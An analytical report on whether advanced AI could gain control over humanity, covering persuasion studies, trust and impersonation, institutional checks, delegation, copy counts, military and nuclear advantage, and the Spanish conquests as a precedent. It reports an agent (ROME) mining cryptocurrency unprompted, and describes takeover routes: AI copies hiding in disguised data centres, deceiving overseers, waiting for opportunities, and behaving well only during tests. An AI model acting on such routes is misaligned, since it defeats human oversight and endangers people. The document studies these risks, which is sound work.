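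Studies that compare AI with human persuaders often use amateurs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI competed against professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. AI persuaded people more reliably than the experts did, even though the experts could choose their issues, research them in advance, practise for hours and win £1,000 bonuses.

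AI can also change what people do. The same study found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two studies of 14,779 British adults, in which models tried to persuade them to sign a real petition with their name and email address or to donate to the organisation behind it. The effects were sizeable, but signing a petition takes a minute and risks little, so these results are weaker evidence of whether an AI could get someone to break the law or betray an employer.

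### What makes a model persuasive

Larger models are more persuasive, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that other changes matter at least as much.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a program trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
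| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving or training the model on information about the person | 0.4 |

If the trend for size continued, raising the effect by another 10 points only by making models larger would take about two million times as much computing power. The trend is uncertain for the leading companies' models, which differ in so many other ways that the researchers found no reliable effect of size among them. A small model that anyone could run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o once it had help choosing its replies.

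The researchers estimated that the amount of information a model provides explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the models tested, and 75% among those from leading companies. Each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use evidence. Telling a model to appeal to a person's moral values worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* supports this explanation, since coached experts could match an AI limited to their writing speed and message length. Today's advantage therefore comes largely from producing relevant facts faster than a person can, with little sign of deeper insight into the individual.

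Many of the claims were inaccurate. When the newer GPT-4o used the evidence-based approach, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, because one model told to invent information was no more persuasive. Honest models might therefore persuade people just as well if they could find enough true claims to make.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the best model, training and instructions would shift people's views by an average of 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. This is a large effect, but far from control over what people believe. The participants were also paid, and it is unclear how many people would otherwise choose to discuss politics with a machine for nine minutes.

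*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that earlier studies of AI persuasion mostly covered public policy and people in the United States and Britain, and did not record how often models used manipulative tactics. It also finds conflicting results on whether tailoring a message to the individual helps, which fits the difference between Salvi's debates and Hackenburg's conversations. None of the experiments tested an AI that had known someone for years, or one that could pay, threaten or blackmail people. A superintelligence might also persuade in ways no current model has tried.

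### From opinions to votes

A shift in opinion on an issue may not change anyone's vote. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether conversations with an AI model could change people's support for a candidate, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland the effects were about 10 points. The US effects may have been smaller because voters already knew the candidates well. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that contact and advertising from real campaigns had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections.

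How much an AI could move a whole electorate depends on how many people it reaches:

average lasting shift = share of voters reached × immediate shift × share of the effect that remains

If an AI had one conversation with 10% of voters a month before the election, moved each by 10 points, and 40% of the effect remained on election day, the average shift across all voters would be 0.4 points. This could decide a very close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. A company whose assistant most voters already used could reach far more than 10% of them, although other campaigns could use similar models to persuade voters the other way.

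The winner of the election would still be a human politician with no duty to obey the AI. To exercise power through that person afterward, the AI would have to remain useful, trusted or feared.

### One person's trust

Some goals require only one willing person. An AI could search among millions of people for someone lonely, greedy or idealistic enough to rent it a computer or carry a package. Persuading a particular official is harder, because the AI cannot move on to someone else if the official refuses.

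Winning a ruler's trust can bring great influence. The Russian mystic Grigori Rasputin held no government office, but Empress Alexandra believed he could help her sick son. While Tsar Nicholas II was away commanding the army in the First World War, she pressed him to appoint and dismiss ministers on Rasputin's advice. Historians disagree about how much Rasputin decided. His influence depended entirely on the imperial couple, and it made him so many enemies that a group of nobles murdered him in December 1916. An AI with copies in many places would be harder to kill, but its influence would also end if the ruler stopped listening or lost power.

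A deceiver can also impersonate someone who already has authority. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with AI-generated fakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and sent about $25 million to the criminals behind them. The criminals didn't have to earn the employee's trust, because the employee already trusted the chief financial officer. But they got a single sum of money and no lasting control of the company, which could then change how it approved payments.

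### What institutions require

Organisations usually require much more than one person's consent before they give anyone lasting authority. To enter the Swedish parliament, for example, a person has to join or found a party and then get a high place on its candidate list. Voters can support a particular candidate, but only a handful of lower-ranked candidates have won seats this way. Dal Bó and colleagues report that 72% of the members elected in 2010 had previously won a seat on a local council for the same party. Party colleagues had therefore usually had years to watch them before giving them national office.

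Requiring several people to agree can protect an organisation even from a very persuasive AI. If an AI had a 90% chance of persuading each of ten officials, and each decided independently, its chance of persuading all ten would be 35%. With a 50% chance for each, the chance would be about one in a thousand. Banks use the same principle when they require two employees to approve a large payment.

The protection is much weaker when people do not decide independently. Subordinates may approve whatever their boss has signed, and members of a committee often follow one another. If all ten officials asked the same AI for advice, it might need only one convincing argument. For real protection, an organisation would need at least some people to check the facts without that AI's help.

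People can also take back the authority they grant, as when company boards dismiss chief executives or voters remove governments. Barak and Edelman think a sensible board would not blindly trust an AI chief executive whose strategy nobody could explain, since people already argue about how well human chief executives perform. But an AI could start as an adviser, explain each proposal and build a good record. If its advice were usually right, managers might stop checking it long before anyone gave the AI a formal position, and the board could find it hard to go back to making decisions without it.

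Grace describes another route, in which AI systems own nothing, cannot vote and are generally distrusted, but are very persuasive. They claim to be an oppressed minority who suffer, and there is a constant risk that people will choose to give them power. Legal rights would require a law or a court ruling, which takes far more support than finding an accomplice does. But if legislators were convinced, an AI could own property, make contracts and perhaps stand for office without needing a human to act on its behalf.

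## Could these advantages add up to control over humanity?

A superintelligence that tried to take over the world would face people with powerful AI of their own. Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that this makes the usual comparison with chess misleading. A grandmaster plays alone against the program, but people defending a bank or a country would use every tool they could get.

### People with AI tools

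Barak and Edelman divide AI systems by the goals they pursue. A short-term AI produces something that people can judge when it is finished, such as a bridge design or software. A long-term AI makes plans that stretch over years and involve many people, so nobody can be sure a plan is good until they carry it out. Taking over the world is a long-term goal, and an AI that pursued it would have to be stronger than people using short-term AI, who would be much harder to beat than people today.

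Barak and Edelman illustrate the difference with two ways of running a company. In the first, human managers consult an AI adviser. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the managers can check whether market share rises. In the second, an AI chief executive follows a strategy too complicated to explain, like a chess program that gives up its queen after examining an enormous number of continuations. The directors would have to trust it for years before they saw any benefit. Barak and Edelman expect the AI chief executive to have little advantage over a human one, because the world is so chaotic that events soon diverge from elaborate plans.

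They also thought long-term planners would be hard to train. Developers often train an AI by rewarding it when it succeeds. If each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, the AI completes 10 actions 60% of the time but 100 actions only 0.6% of the time, so on long tasks it rarely receives the reward it needs to learn from.

AI agents have since become much better at long tasks. If the time horizons that METR measures kept doubling at their recent rate, they would grow from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months. The training problem therefore looks less serious than it did in 2022. But METR's 27-hour tasks have checkable answers. Even writing a program that takes a week is a short-term goal in Barak and Edelman's sense, because people can test the program at the end. Success at such tasks is weak evidence that an AI could run a company well for ten years.

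The argument from chaos is stronger against an AI that follows a fixed plan than against one that adapts. An AI that handled each week's surprises better than its rivals could pull ahead without predicting anything a year away.

Chess also suggests that people with AI tools may not stay competitive. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of a human and a program used to beat programs playing alone. Major tournaments for such teams seem to have ended, presumably because the human no longer added anything. If the same happened in business or war, people would depend entirely on their AI tools' loyalty.

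### Does a takeover need too many steps?

Even an AI that planned well might fail because it had to overcome too many different obstacles. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argues this in *2023*, an essay he published in 2026 and named after the year he formed his opinions. He expects machines to become more intelligent than people, probably within a decade, but thinks a combination of four obstacles would stop an AI with no safeguards from taking over the world.

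*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, a reply to Ball, answers them one at a time.

| Obstacle | Ball's argument | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Acting in the world takes money | In 2026 an experimental agent called ROME began mining cryptocurrency during its training, without instructions to do so |
| Complex systems | Nobody can predict exactly how an economy or an ecosystem will react | The AI only has to handle them better than people do |
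| Hidden knowledge | Much of what the chipmaker TSMC knows is secret, or nobody has written it down | Nine TSMC engineers photographed more than 1,000 images of a secret process |
| Human oversight | Many procedures need a person's approval | People might not realise they were dealing with a superintelligence, or it might deceive them |

Some of these replies are weak. ROME diverted some idle processors, which is far less than an AI would need to pay for an army. Photographs do not capture the skills that TSMC's staff hold only collectively, and the company discovered the theft. The reply about complex systems is much stronger. Ball imagines a dry planet where rain is about to fall, and points out that no mind could predict exactly where its rivers will run in 50 years. But an AI competing with people for land there would only need to predict the rivers' paths better than they did.

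Ball's point about the combination depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose a takeover needs ten steps, and each attempt at a step has a 50% chance of working. With one attempt at each, the AI would complete all ten about once in a thousand times. If it can keep trying until people discover it, then

chance of completing a step = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

where p is the chance that an attempt works and d is the chance that a failed attempt exposes the AI. If d is 10%, the AI completes all ten steps 39% of the time. If d is 50%, it does so less than 2% of the time. A long list of obstacles therefore protects people only if they notice the failures and act on them.

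### Control that people hand over

An AI could skip many of these steps if people had already put it in charge. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how this might happen without any rebellion. A company that lets AI make decisions works faster than its rivals, so the rivals have to do the same. Business then becomes too fast and complicated for human managers to follow, which gives companies a reason to delegate even more. Armies face similar pressure, because a force without AI would lose to one that had it. Eventually, switching the systems off would be as disruptive as switching off the power grid.

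Each of these decisions could be sensible on its own. The procedures Ball relies on might formally remain in place, with people approving proposals they could no longer evaluate. However, depending on a machine is different from losing control to it. People already depend on the power grid, which has no aims. The danger arises if the AI's aims differ from ours and it resists correction, or if nobody can tell whether it would.

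This process would probably leave different AI systems in charge of different things, under different owners. No single system would then control everything. If one misbehaved, the others might resist it, depending on how the systems treated one another.

### The argument from numbers

AI systems might not need to be much cleverer than people if there were enough of them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems have roughly human abilities and work together to overthrow humanity. He then estimates how many there could be. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level system could soon run a huge number of copies:

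copies running for a year = calculations used in training ÷ calculations one copy needs per year

For example, suppose training took 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy took 10¹⁴ a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year. The computing power used in training could then run about 300 million copies for a year. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates several hundred million copies. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers.

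Copies of an AI might also think faster than people. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* calculates that 10,000 copies working at ten times human speed would do about 274 years of work in a day.

Karnofsky thinks the AI systems would first look for somewhere safe to run, so that people couldn't stop them by switching off the computers. They might persuade or pay people to rent servers for them, or make a company's data centre appear to be doing its normal work while they used it for themselves. They would otherwise behave well and wait for a good opportunity, as people planning a revolution often do. Even if some of them occasionally misbehaved, the world might not stop using AI.

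The calculation shows that 300 million copies could exist, but not that they would gain control over humanity. At first, they would all run in data centers owned by someone else and be unable to do physical work themselves. Their numbers would not shorten the wait for a factory or a laboratory. Copies of one model would also share its weaknesses, so a trick that worked against one might work against all of them.

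The assumption that the AI systems would cooperate matters even more. Several hundred million of them working for thousands of rival owners would be more like a labour force than an army. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or countries would not help if the systems on every side preferred to cooperate with each other. This is correct, but his argument then depends mainly on whether they would cooperate, which his calculation cannot establish.

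### Would a military lead be enough?

A country with the best AI might gain control of the others by force. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* attributes much of the recent interest in this possibility to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In 2024 he compared it to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and its troops were dug in, but the American-led coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

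Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would compress decades of military research into a few years. In the simplest version of this argument,

lead in military technology = lead in AI × speed-up in military research

With a two-year lead and a tenfold speed-up in research, a country would be 20 years ahead in weapons design, but it would still have to test the weapons and manufacture them in large numbers. By the time of the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition had already built its guided bombs and stealth aircraft and trained people to use them. A country's military advantage would therefore depend on how much AI sped up the whole process, and that speed-up may be much smaller than the one for research.

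Defeating an army is also easier than controlling a country. In 1991, a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. In 2003, American-led forces took Baghdad in about three weeks and then fought insurgents for years. An AI with millions of robot soldiers might avoid that problem, since robots would not get tired or go home, but it would first need someone to build them.

### Nuclear weapons

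Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study technology and national security, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States cannot simply dictate to Russia, even though the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, because Russia can threaten nuclear war over anything it cares about enough. The threat works as long as Russia has a secure second strike, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker.

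They see three ways in which a country might use AI to remove an opponent's second strike.

| Method | How AI might help | What would still stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy all the weapons first | Combine sonar, satellite and magnetic data to find submarines, and recognise mobile launchers in satellite images | Decoys, recordings of submarine noise, netting over roads |
| Prevent the order to fire | Break into the networks that carry orders | Duplicate networks, bunkers 700 metres deep, and letters on British submarines that may order a strike if the country is destroyed |
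| Shoot down the missiles | Tell real warheads from decoys, and design better interceptors | Hundreds of missiles that arrive within 30 minutes, or bombs that come by sea |

An attacker would need extraordinary reliability to destroy all of a country's nuclear submarines and mobile launchers. Suppose the country has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is only 33%. With a 99.9% chance for each target, it rises to 90%. That leaves a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

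The attacker also could not rehearse against the real targets, because a rehearsal might look like the start of a war. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply believe an AI that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* likewise concludes that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible, but that success would not be certain enough to justify the risk.

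In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks that falling costs could change this by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cuts the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 and the other side has no such help, building more interceptors makes sense. The leading country could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with enough radar and laser satellites to search the oceans for submarines. Very accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks a first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and that leaders might be more willing to order one as a result.

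The tenfold fall in cost looks optimistic. Pimpale bases part of the case on the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and administration make up 49% to 69% of their spending, and the rest goes mainly on making and launching rockets. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. To reach tenfold, it would also have to cut the remaining costs by about two-thirds to four-fifths. Some of that remaining money also goes on mental work, such as quality engineering, but much of it goes on welding, assembly and materials. Pimpale's forecast does not assume better robots, and without them it is hard to see where the rest of the savings would come from.

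AI may also help the side that is hiding. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, researcher Edward Geist expects AI to make deception more effective, creating a "fog of war machine" that helps deterrence survive. Hendrycks and colleagues list the same kind of machine among the inventions that might undermine deterrence, since it could hide an attack and not just a missile launcher.

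Nuclear deterrence would offer less protection against an AI that acted for itself, because it might not fear the loss of cities as a government does. Missiles could destroy data centres the AI needed, but few governments would fire at data centres on their own territory. Nuclear weapons also would not stop an AI from gaining influence inside a government by giving good advice.

### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

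Rivals could act before the leader in AI has a superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any country that seemed close to dominating the world through AI could expect others to disable its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals would fear that the country might use a superintelligence against them or lose control of it.

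Sabotage could start quietly. Spies would find out what the project was doing, and hackers or bribed employees could then corrupt the training so that the finished AI performed badly. Training runs are unpredictable, so the developers might not realise that anyone had interfered. If this failed, a rival could hack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort it could fire missiles at the building. Burying the data centre would be expensive, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

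MAIM depends on rivals noticing the danger in time. An important advance in AI could be much harder to spot than a mass missile launch, because it might consist of a better training method running in an ordinary-looking data centre. Pimpale points out that sabotage works only early on, because a leader that is far enough ahead already has trained systems, which it could copy to many places and use to defend its computers. A rival that waited for clear evidence might therefore act too late, while a nervous one might start a war over a harmless project. To reduce these risks, Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections and placing data centres far from cities.

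The threat would also do little about an AI that every major country was already using. MAIM gives governments a way to stop one another, but only if they can tell which project to stop.

### How long must a lead last?

A lead in AI is decisive only if it lasts long enough for its holder to turn it into power that rivals cannot undo. Breaking into a computer network may take hours, but the satellites and interceptors that Pimpale describes would take years to build, and rivals would see them going up. Epoch AI estimated a half-year gap between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity. That would be enough time for many break-ins, but not enough to build a missile shield.

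The gap could matter much more if progress suddenly sped up. In the discussion under Grace's post on decisive strategic advantage, Paul Christiano gave the example of a company with 0.01% of the world's resources. If AI research abruptly became far more valuable than everything else, the company might end up with 90%. If the change came slowly, other people would notice and invest in AI research too. Christiano also thought governments would be more likely to seize a very productive company's assets than to become its victims.

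According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a leader with a nearly certain way to win would have a strong reason to use it at once, because its rivals might soon catch up. The essay also distinguishes capabilities that a country can reveal from those that work only in secret. A country with a missile shield could announce it and make demands without attacking. A secret swarm of drones would be useless as a threat, since rivals who learned of it could prepare. An AI hiding from people would have to rely on secret capabilities, so it could not find out whether people would give in to a threat without first revealing itself.

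### The Spanish conquests

The Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire is the best-known case of a small group taking over a large society. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), Daniel Kokotajlo drew a lesson for AI from this conquest and two similar campaigns. The table uses his figures.

| | Hernán Cortés, Mexico | Francisco Pizarro, Peru | Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean |
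|---|---|---|---|
| European force | About 500 at first, about 1,000 in the final assault | 168 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Technology | Steel, horses and guns, all new to the Aztecs | The same advantages over the Incas | Better ships, but some opponents had more cannons |
| Disease | Smallpox during the war | An epidemic before he arrived | Not a factor |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors | Some Inca generals | Enemies of the rulers he attacked |
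| What he won | An empire, in about two years | An empire, though resistance lasted until 1572 | Strategic ports |

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region with better, but not vastly better, technology and cunning than its opponents. Conquerors such as Cortés knew little about the places they invaded and even fought among themselves. Cortés was acting illegally and had to defeat a larger Spanish force that came to arrest him. An AI might likewise gain control without miraculous inventions.

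But Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army that took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. According to Oxford University Press (2021), the story that 500 Spaniards toppled the empire is a myth that ignores tens of thousands of Mesoamerican warriors, guides and translators. The historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war, according to Publishers Weekly. *Making Historical Arguments*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, counts hundreds of thousands of other Aztec subjects as "passive allies" who helped by staying at home. It calls the empire's political tensions its crippling weakness.

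Technology still mattered, but it did not make the Spaniards unbeatable. HistoryNet describes their arms as superior in almost every category, with iron, steel and cavalry against wood and stone. Yet trained Tlaxcalan soldiers drove back Cortés's horsemen in their first clash, and in 1520 the Aztecs forced the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses. The survivors took shelter in Tlaxcala, whose people could have destroyed them but joined them instead.

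Readers of Kokotajlo's essay, including Matthew Barnett, argued that disease was the main cause. Smallpox killed leaders and soldiers throughout Mexico, and Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, until the late 19th century. Kokotajlo at first accepted that the lesson might apply only in times of chaos, but withdrew that concession after reading three long histories. Albuquerque's victories support Kokotajlo because they did not depend on an epidemic, but Albuquerque captured ports, which is much less than ruling the countries behind them. Restall, whom ICT quotes, considers disease, political rivalries and Spanish steel all important.

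Kokotajlo also denies choosing only the successes, but there were notable failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom only four survived. He had the same kind of weapons as Cortés, but he found no empire with a capital to seize and no large army of discontented subjects to join him. Albuquerque himself failed to take the port of Aden in 1513.

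The Tlaxcalans' reasons for allying with Spain seem to be the part of this history most relevant to AI. They had an old enemy nearby, and a few hundred strangers with useful weapons must have looked like a manageable risk. Spain later broke its promises to its allies and ruled them too. A government losing a war, or a company losing its market, might accept an AI's help for similar reasons. As Kokotajlo suggests, the conflict might then look like one group of people fighting another, with the AI advising the winners and ending up in charge.

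People today have two advantages over the Aztecs: they have been discussing this danger for decades, and they own the factories that make the AI's computers.

### What the outcome depends on

Whether AI could take control seems to depend mostly on how far ahead the strongest system is, how many others come close to it, whether the systems cooperate, and what people have already put them in charge of.

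| | AI runs little without people | AI runs armies, factories and networks |
|---|---|---|
| One system far ahead | It must hide and recruit helpers, so it needs a long lead | A short lead may be enough |
| Several comparable systems that oppose one another | People can use some to catch the others | Any one system would meet resistance, but a war between them could be disastrous for people |
| Several comparable systems that cooperate | People can still cut off their electricity, if they act in time | People may have no means of resisting |

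Having more AI systems can therefore make people safer or less safe. In a 2007 talk, which a reader transcribed under Grace's post, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro suggested a society of many AI systems and people under a shared constitution. The machines could supervise one another, since people would think too slowly to do it. This would fail if the machines preferred to protect one another. Keeping AI rare would not remove the danger either, because Karnofsky notes that a single escaped system could copy itself with little competition for computers.

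Rivalry between AI systems would not be enough to protect people either. The conquistadors betrayed and fought one another throughout their campaigns and still conquered the peoples they invaded. Rival systems would have to be willing to side with people. Developers can partly test this by letting one AI misbehave and checking whether others report it, but an AI that recognised the test might report misbehaviour only during tests.

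People have the most direct influence over which systems AI is put in charge of. An AI that only answers questions would have to acquire money, helpers and weapons before it could threaten anyone, and each attempt could expose it. An AI that already directed an army's drones and supplies could skip those steps, because it would become a threat as soon as it stopped following orders.
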